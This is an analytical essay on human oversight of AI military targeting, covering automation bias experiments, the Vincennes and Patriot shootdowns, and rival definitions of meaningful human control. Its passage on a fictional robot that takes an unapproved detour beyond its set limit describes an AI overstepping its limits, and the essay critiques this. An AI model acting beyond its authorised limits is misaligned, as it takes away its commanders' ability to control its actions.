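The reviewer in the last row catches half of the errors despite being unable to tell them from sound proposals. A high catch rate is therefore evidence of skill only if the reviewer also accepts most of the sound proposals.

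Which reviewer is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let W be the harm from approving a wrong proposal and R the harm from rejecting a sound one. The total harm is 80W + 18R for the reviewer in the second row and 40W + 90R for the stricter reviewer in the third, so the stricter reviewer does less harm when W is more than 1.8 times R. In a planned air strike, W should be many times R, because a wrong approval can kill a family, while a wrongly rejected building will usually still be there the next day. For a ship's crew with a missile approaching, R may be larger than W, because the ship could be sunk if they reject a correct warning.

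The number of proposals matters as much as the quality of review. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. If 10% of the proposals are wrong in both cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the army would go from approving two wrong targets a year to approving four a day. The software could be more accurate than the analysts it replaced and still lead to many more mistaken attacks.

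### Two experiments with pictures of aircraft

Very few experiments have measured how well soldiers catch a machine's mistakes. The most relevant one, with American cadets, repeats an earlier test on the general public. In that earlier test, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants saw pictures of aircraft, some with features partly or fully hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

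In most rounds, participants then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

When an algorithm gave the advice, the chance that participants changed their answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern. They argue that people with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little overestimate their understanding of it, and people with more know when to check. Participants were more likely to change their answers when the pictures were harder, and less likely if they had done well during practice.

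Changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was often sensible. The curve measures willingness to defer to a machine, which is related to automation bias but distinct from it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last two rows of the table cover the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

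| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected the algorithm's correct advice, by the researchers' measure | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, but a gap remained when the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. The estimated chance of following the advice was then 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

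The type of adviser made no significant difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers see this as good calibration, meaning that the cadets' trust matched the adviser's reliability. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label they responded to in this experiment carried no information. An army that overstated how well it had tested its software could mislead them in the same way.

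The published counts give reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. According to the paper, the counts cover only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and the algorithm gave advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The paper's total for the cadets is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer after the algorithm confirmed it would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

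The same problem may make the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. Wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong, and members of the public probably started with a wrong answer more often.

The study's design has other limits. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. They can't show that West Point's training caused the difference, because cadets also differ from other students in ways the adjustments may miss. The test took a median of 12 minutes and had no real consequences. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

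Two features of the experiment probably make automation bias look rarer than it would be in a targeting cell. First, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Maven user may first see an object with a yellow box already around it. Second, the advice was wrong about half the time, while an operational system may be right for days. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

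### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicted the Pentagon's first account on almost every important point. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Pentagon had first said the aircraft was diving from below 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing through about 10,000 feet, flying more slowly and within the corridor.

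Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, but the crew misread the data, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. One operator also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer passed information to the captain without adequately verifying it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

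The display made this mistake easier to make because consoles showed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing or diving. After the inquiry, the Pentagon decided to change how the ships displayed information about approaching targets and to test operators' psychological readiness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

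Kahn and colleagues treat the accident as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis had identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The reported findings support only the narrower claim that Aegis supplied accurate measurements that should have made the crew doubt they were facing an attack. A person who misreads a number under stress hasn't decided to distrust the machine, so training people to trust machines more might not have helped.

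The machine was wrong in the 2003 accidents involving Patriot, an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

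In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria for one. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply, possibly because the Tornado's own equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

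| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error | None in the main altitude and speed data | Software classified a friendly jet as a missile |
| Display | Altitude shown without its direction of change | Symbol for an incoming missile |
| Training and procedure | Officer passed on readings without adequate checks | Crew learned to trust the system and fire early |
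| Time to decide | Less than 4 minutes | About 1 minute |

People decided to fire on Flight 655 with good data in front of them, so manual control didn't prevent the disaster. Whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner would have depended on the rules in force. A rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came too close could have killed the same passengers.

A person also approved the shot at the Tornado, so the crew were "in the loop", but they added little judgement to the software's. The accident supports having a mode that holds fire when the only evidence of an attack is the software's classification. Such a mode would be risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have reached the battery in that minute.

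### The case for relying on the machine

The Vincennes incident supports the argument that automation can reduce human error. Software doesn't get frightened, and it can monitor an aircraft's altitude continuously while a crew is fighting gunboats. One officer who used Lavender told Abraham they had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

People also can't examine most of the available evidence without help. According to CSIS, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, analysts could in principle spend far longer on each target, and the software might find a recent photograph of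 a school playground that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

More accurate software can make up for complacent reviewers. Suppose a better system gets 99% of its proposals right, and reviewers grow so used to this that they catch only 20% of its errors. They approve 8 wrong proposals in every 1,000, compared with 40 when careful reviewers check a system that is right 90% of the time. But if the army then uses the software's speed to attack ten times as many targets, the number of wrong approvals rises to 80. CSIS describes a similar tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States could strike in a day.

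There is little direct evidence that targeting software reduces errors. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had raised accuracy and reduced harm to civilians, but the quoted statement contains no figures. In CSIS's strongest example, an American unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. That is impressive evidence of productivity, but it doesn't show how often either group chose the wrong target.

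Some of the evidence conflicts with this. The Post reported that an internal audit had found one of Israel's language-processing tools less accurate than a human officer. The army also used software to estimate how many civilians were in an area, partly from phone connections to mobile masts. Human Rights Watch considers this kind of data too imprecise for military decisions, especially after power cuts and damage to Gaza's phone network. People whose phones are dead can't be counted this way, so an attack may seem safer than it is.

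A fair test would have one group of analysts assess a sample of targets with the software and another group assess the same targets without it, then compare both sets of assessments with what investigators later established about each site. It would need to count mistaken attacks in total as well as per target, because the total could rise even if the error rate fell, if there were more attacks.

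### Which remedies help

The most promising remedy is to give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the machine. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors and a second team with different evidence catches 60% of the rest, 16 remain. If the second team reads the same file and misses the same errors, all 40 remain. At Minab, a recent image of the school might have stopped the attack, but another look at the old map would not have helped. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently.

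A second team of reviewers also rejects some sound proposals that the first team approved. If each team turns down 10% of the sound proposals it sees, the number rejected out of 900 rises from 90 to 171. The extra rejections are acceptable when the target is a building and the alternative may be killing the people who live there, but not when a missile is approaching.

Reviewers also need to know where a proposal came from. The Washington Post reported that Israeli analysts could open a prediction to see the information behind it, but that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish between algorithms and human sources. A commander could therefore mistake a software prediction and an analyst's report based on it for two independent findings, the same double counting that causes errors in sensor-fusion software.

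A minimum review time is easy to impose and to audit. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine, militaries may sacrifice human consideration for speed, and a minimum would work against that. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or 42 people working one eight-hour shift each, a small fraction of the staff that Maven reportedly saves. But someone who looks at the same label for 20 minutes may learn no more than in 20 seconds, so the rule should also specify what to examine. In air defence, where the whole decision may take only a minute, software can instead delay firing until the last moment at which an interception is still likely to work, which might have saved the Tornado.

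Showing the machine's uncertainty should help reviewers decide which proposals to check most closely. If a system marks 200 of its 1,000 proposals as doubtful and those contain 70 of the 100 errors, reviewers can concentrate on them. This fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, as with the unfamiliar radar in an earlier section. The cadets' response to a meaningless label also shows that people may act on a statement of reliability without being able to test it. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations of the machine's reasoning can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

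The most direct way to measure reviewers is to plant proposals known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. The check on Lavender that Abraham describes measured the software's accuracy, not the officers'. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from a formality. Planting sound proposals would show how often reviewers reject them unnecessarily. The test cases have to resemble the software's actual errors, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Organisers also need a reliable block on attacks against planted targets, which makes the method safer in exercises than in a live operation.

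Training probably helps, but the kind matters. The Patriot crew had plenty of training, and it taught them to trust the system. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI deferred to the algorithm more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course could conceivably increase automation bias. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course. Crews need practice both on cases where the system fails and on cases where it is right and their own first impression is wrong. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes the chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, on the need to build operators' trust when they have only seconds to act. Trust saves time, but operators should learn the system's error rates as well as its strengths.

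None of these measures will do much if commanders reward only the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures directing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause errors even if no individual is biased. Abraham's sources describe a similar situation, in which officers treated Lavender's selections almost as orders while superiors shouted for more targets. A commander can change those incentives by limiting the number of targets per reviewer, requiring a written reason for each approval and crediting reviewers for the errors they find.

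## What meaningful human control requires

An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a proposed target is male has approved the attack but played little part in deciding on it. Such an approval lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the idea has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Campaigners, philosophers and armed forces describe it differently, and some of their accounts would allow weapons that others would forbid.

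### A British promise

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", yet the defence ministry had written in its 2011 doctrine that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry added that such an attack could be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

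Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so a promise of "human control" might not rule anything out. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three conditions. People need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

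Later in 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". Britain was the only one of 26 states to reply that existing law was sufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The phrase became a major theme of the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, but many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that without them it was unclear what people had to control. For example, a crew that can switch a gun on and off controls the weapon but not each shot.

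### Information, time and a way to stop

By 2016, the campaigners had a fuller account. Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- a framework of accountability that includes those who make and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

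The group treats control as a matter of degree. In surroundings of equal complexity, a larger search area or a longer search means less control, because the commander's information becomes less complete and less current. Suppose a commander knows that a square kilometre of farmland contains no civilian vehicles when a drone takes off, and that one enters every ten minutes on average. If arrivals are independent, the chance that at least one has entered after t minutes is

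1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance is 39% after 5 minutes and 86% after 20. If the area is twice as large and twice as many vehicles enter it, the chance after 5 minutes rises to 63%. On a stretch of open sea that one civilian vessel enters each day, the chance is only 1.4% after 20 minutes. This is why Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area at sea better than a small one on land.

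The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and campaigners, set a stricter test in 2014. It requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. Because nearly every weapon in history fails this test, it can't identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

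Horowitz and Scharre ask for less. In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers and trainers must also have made the weapon controllable. A person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about any of the shots, would not meet this standard. By contrast, a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but combines their readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation.

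These accounts differ most on whether operators must be able to stop an attack after launch. ICRAC requires this for every attack, Horowitz and Scharre don't require it, and Article 36 says it may be necessary when a weapon operates for a long time. Article 36's position seems the most reasonable, since a shell's half-minute flight leaves very little time for circumstances to change, unlike an attack that lasts two hours.

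### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may fail this test even though their own brain caused the action. The paper applies the theory to people and machines acting together, and derives two necessary conditions for control.

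The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wouldn't attack a building with children in it, the system should behave differently when children are there. It must behave correctly both in the actual situation and in situations where the relevant facts are different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this test. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The radar-image network described earlier, which could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, has the same defect.

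The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system and was in a position to understand it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, operators should check before a mission whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible.

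Under this account, control depends on how the whole arrangement would behave if the facts changed. It doesn't require a live radio link, and having a person watch a screen isn't enough. This is a better test than whether someone is "in the loop", but it is much harder to apply, because testers can't try every situation and the account doesn't specify how reliable the response has to be. The account also allows the system to track the reasons of designers or legislators rather than the operator's, so people still have to settle whose reasons count when these conflict. Meeting the test doesn't guarantee good conduct, because a weapon under human control can still faithfully carry out a cruel plan.

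### Judgment and command

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012. Horowitz and Scharre list measures that the original directive attached to it, including realistic tests against adaptive opponents, hardware and software safeties, limits on operating time, protection against tampering, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training. These measures are concrete and testable, but the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

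Article 36 concedes that "appropriate" and "meaningful" are equally vague until someone specifies what they require. The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more, because a commander can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas control suggests some continuing influence over what happens afterward. The UN talks have since adopted wording that includes both.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that command should replace control. They say that requiring constant supervision gives an opponent a link to jam and slows decisions that have to be fast. Their model is mission command, under which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the result. Kate Devitt had already used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions given to a weapon in advance, modelled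 on those that patients leave for their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the robot to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the best detour would add 7%. The robot requests approval, but the message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative that serves the commander's intent.

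That is a sensible result for an ambulance. In an attack, a drone behaving the same way might go just outside its permitted area to follow a lorry because its mission was to destroy lorries. The commander could not reverse that decision afterwards. For weapons, at least, the limits have to override the purpose, which leaves the machine with much less initiative than the example suggests.

Mission command also depends on the subordinate being a person. A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and can go to prison for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and rely instead on tested limits and on accountability at the level of the military unit. Their proposal is closer to how armies delegate authority than a demand for constant control is. But it makes the morality of the machine's actions depend almost entirely on the commander's instructions,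 and the published example doesn't test such instructions on a decision to kill.

### What the law asks of a commander

The main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of the same rules as customary law. According to ICRC guidance, the rules apply to AI as they do to any other means of warfare.

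| Rule | What people must judge beforehand | What people must judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a military target in the present circumstances? | Has anything changed, such as soldiers surrendering? |
| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the direct military advantage? | Has the harm or the advantage changed enough to alter the answer? |
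| Precautions | Have we done everything feasible to verify the target and to choose a weapon and method that spare civilians? | Do we now need to cancel or suspend the attack? |
| Review of new weapons | Would using this weapon be unlawful in some or all circumstances? | None, because the review comes before use |

Software can most easily distinguish military targets from civilian objects when the targets are military by nature. A tank's shape is strong evidence of what it is, whereas a lorry becomes a target only through its use or purpose, such as carrying ammunition. The ICRC therefore recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Judgement would still be needed, because destroying even a tank must offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying an abandoned one far behind the front may offer none.

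Proportionality is harder still. Suppose a commander expects an attack on a lorry to kill one bystander and accepts this because the lorry is carrying shells to guns that are firing on a town. If the guns stop firing for good an hour later, most of the attack's advantage disappears, but a drone's camera can't detect that change because the lorry looks the same and the bystander is still there.

A commander could program a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, but the right maximum depends on what the attack would achieve that day. Article 36 argues that there is no formula for the point at which harm becomes excessive, and that finding it takes moral judgement. Better sensors could improve the estimate of how many people are nearby, but they would not determine how many deaths would be excessive.

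The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. A weapon that can't be recalled after firing isn't automatically unlawful, since ordinary shells can't be recalled either. But if a drone with a fibre-optic link could do the same job and let an operator call off the attack, the commander needs a reason for sending one that can't be stopped.

Weapons reviews have a different weakness, because states review their own weapons and at least one, Britain, keeps the results secret. In a briefing for the UN talks, Article 36 (2016) counted six states that had outlined their review procedures in discussions of autonomous weapons. A review also examines only one version of a weapon, so it may not cover software that engineers later retrain.

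All these duties fall on people. Marco Sassòli, a law professor, told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". The ICRC likewise holds that the law requires human assessments specific to the context. Software can help a commander comply, for example by rejecting objects that don't look like tanks, but the commander still has to judge whether it will do that well enough in the place where it will be used.

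### Whether existing law is enough

In 2013 Britain held that existing law could regulate autonomous weapons without a new treaty. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school of thought that treats meaningful human control only as a design principle for complying with that law. Another school regards it as a further requirement, so a weapon that satisfied every existing rule could still be unlawful without it.

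The case for relying on existing law is that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology. A commander who releases a drone in a crowded town without knowing what it will hit breaks that law. At least 30 countries also have supervised automatic defences, and few people have questioned their legality.

Article 36 replies that the law requires a judgement for each "attack" but does not define what counts as one. A single attack can include several targets, so if a commander sends 20 drones to hunt vehicles in a district for six hours, lawyers could count one attack or 20. If they count one, a single assessment at the start covers all six hours. People would then make far fewer of the decisions the rules were written for, even though no rule had changed.

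This is a good argument for adding limits on area, duration and number of targets, even for those who think the existing principles are sound. It is a weaker argument for adding only the phrase "meaningful human control". Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons don't inherently violate the laws of war but differ enough from earlier weapons to need an additional standard. Yet Cook also calls the phrase "useless, and potentially harmful" unless states say what it means in practice.

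How far existing law constrains commanders is partly a factual question, which depends on how armies interpret "attack" and whether courts or other states object. Whether to accept the remaining uncertainty is a question of values, and states that value military flexibility more will tolerate more of it.

### Who answers for a mistaken attack

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates for that responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills someone. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't predict the choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong if it would be unfair to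 blame any of them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines such responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. The chain does exist, but that doesn't answer Sparrow, because everyone in it may have contributed to a death without any of them knowing enough, or being careless enough, to deserve blame. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting a commander who lacked these would make the commander a scapegoat.

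Comparing the commander to a drunk driver is a better reply. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and releases it in a town anyway, is responsible for taking that risk, even without knowing which vehicle it will hit. If the manufacturer hid the error rate, the manufacturer bears much of the responsibility. The responsibility gap remains when nobody knew the error rate or could reasonably have found it out. Honest testing and good records would make such cases rarer.

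Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that somebody is to blame. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot accidents of 2003 as a real example. The crew that fired on the British Tornado had approved the shot, but the software's error and the crew's training make it hard to blame them. Under international law, a state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty.

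Whether a responsibility gap exists in a given case therefore depends on who knew what. Sparrow's conclusion follows only for those who make the value judgment that compensation from a state is an inadequate response to a death for which no person is to blame.

### Dignity

Some opponents would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never made a mistake. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic describe life-and-death decisions as a power previously reserved for humans. On this view, a person is entitled to have another person recognise what killing them would mean, which software that matches a body to a target profile can't do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* treats dignity as a separate source of human duties, alongside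 humanitarian law and responsibility.

Critics reply that war has never offered much recognition of this kind. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the soldiers there, and a landmine detonates without anyone considering the victim. It is also unclear whether a victim's dignity gains much when an officer spends 20 seconds on the file. Defenders can accept all this and say that those practices are also wrong, or that people should not extend them.

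No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is almost entirely about values. But how far the argument applies depends on what the weapon targets, which is a matter of fact. It applies fully to weapons that target people and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down missiles. A weapon that targets tanks is in between, because its software selects a machine but the attack kills the crew.

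### Unpredictability

The ICRC (2026) argued in June that AI, particularly "non-deterministic AI", makes it even harder for users to know what an autonomous weapon will strike. Non-deterministic software can respond differently to identical inputs. Many trained image classifiers always give the same output for the same image, but they are still unpredictable, mainly because nobody can list all the scenes they will encounter.

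An operator can know what kind of object a weapon will hit without knowing which one. For a radar-seeking weapon such as Harpy, knowing the kind may be enough for meaningful control if the only radars in the area belong to the enemy, but not if a civilian airport is nearby.

This objection depends on facts more than the others do, and better tests or a narrower task could answer it for some weapons. Deciding how much uncertainty to accept also depends on values. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC itself doesn't seek a ban on all autonomous weapons, only on those whose effects operators can't adequately predict and those that target people.

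### Whether machines could obey the law better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can combine more sensor readings than a person can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any attack that broke the programmed rules. If such weapons did kill fewer civilians, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

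This is a serious argument because human soldiers commit atrocities, and the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under stress. But it is a prediction, and no published trial has shown that a weapon selects lawful targets more reliably than people do in comparable conditions. The rules that software can follow most easily are the simplest ones, such as never firing at a marked hospital.

The ICRC (2026) warned states in August that autonomous weapons that target people endanger soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The law forbids attacking these soldiers, but recognising a surrender can depend on a gesture, a dropped rifle or what the rest of the unit is doing. A machine's lack of fear doesn't protect a surrendering soldier if the machine can't recognise the gesture.

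Many of the benefits Arkin describes also don't require a machine to choose targets. An army could use the ethical governor to check attacks that people order and block those that appear unlawful. That would prevent some human errors and crimes without letting software start an attack. It wouldn't help where people are too slow to take part, and it would sometimes block a lawful shot.

Article 36 argues that the law draws its force from people who could break it and choose not to, so handing that choice to software would change what the law is. This objection would remain even if the machines performed well. It may be decisive for someone who thinks soldiers should remain answerable to their own consciences, but someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths has little reason to accept it.

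### Four weapons under four accounts

The table applies the main accounts to four cases from earlier sections. The verdicts are interpretations, since none of the accounts lists these exact cases, and several would change if the details were different.

| Case | Article 36's four elements | Tracking and tracing | US standard | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer choosing its own signals within set limits | Met if the limits are narrow and the crew can switch it off | Doubtful if it can't detect harm to civilians | Probably met | Met |
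| Supervised gun defending a ship | Met at sea for short periods | Met if it reliably separates missiles from aircraft | Met | Met |
| Drone finishing an attack on a marked vehicle after losing its link | Met for seconds, doubtful for many minutes | Doubtful, because it can't respond to a surrender | Met if the operator made an informed choice | Met |
| Drone choosing vehicles within an area | Probably not met | Met only if it detects what makes a vehicle a lawful target | Can be met, after senior review | Met if the limits are clear and binding |

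The ship's gun causes the least disagreement. Article 36 recognised in 2013 that people defend such weapons as lawful on the grounds that the operator understands the sensor and controls when and where it operates. The crew knows what normally flies nearby, and the target is a missile. The gun might still fail ICRAC's test, because nobody can deliberate about a missile that arrives in 17 seconds. If the same ship docks beside an airport, every account except perhaps the loosest reading of command would require a different mode.

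The accounts disagree about the jammer because humanitarian law defines attacks as acts of violence. Much jamming therefore falls outside the detailed rules on attacks, although armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians. An account based on individual attacks gives little guidance on such jamming. Tracking is more demanding here, because it requires the system to respond to the reasons people have for stopping. A jammer that can't tell whether it has silenced an ambulance or an enemy doesn't respond to one of the most important of those reasons.

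A drone that has lost its link is still semi-autonomous under the American directive, because an operator chose the target vehicle. ICRAC would object that nobody can suspend the attack. The tracking account raises a related problem, since the drone will continue its attack even if the crew climbs out with their hands up. An artillery shell would do the same, but few people call artillery uncontrolled for that reason. The most important factor is how long the operator's decision has to remain sound. It probably still is twenty seconds after lock-on, but after a ten-minute search behind smoke, the reasons for it may no longer hold.

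The accounts disagree most clearly about a drone that chooses which vehicle to attack. Suppose a commander allows it to attack one armoured vehicle within an area of four square kilometres during the next half-hour, and recent images show no civilians there. Under the American standard, this could be an appropriate exercise of judgment. Hepworth and colleagues could regard it as a well-written order. Article 36 reads the law as requiring a human judgement about a specific military objective at the time of the attack, but the commander has judged only a category of target and a place.

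If the target list includes lorries, the drone also has to work out how each one is being used, which its camera usually can't show. Tracking then fails because the drone lacks information that better sensors might one day provide. Article 36's objection would still remain, because it concerns who makes the judgement.

### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

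| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system came last. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so the midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

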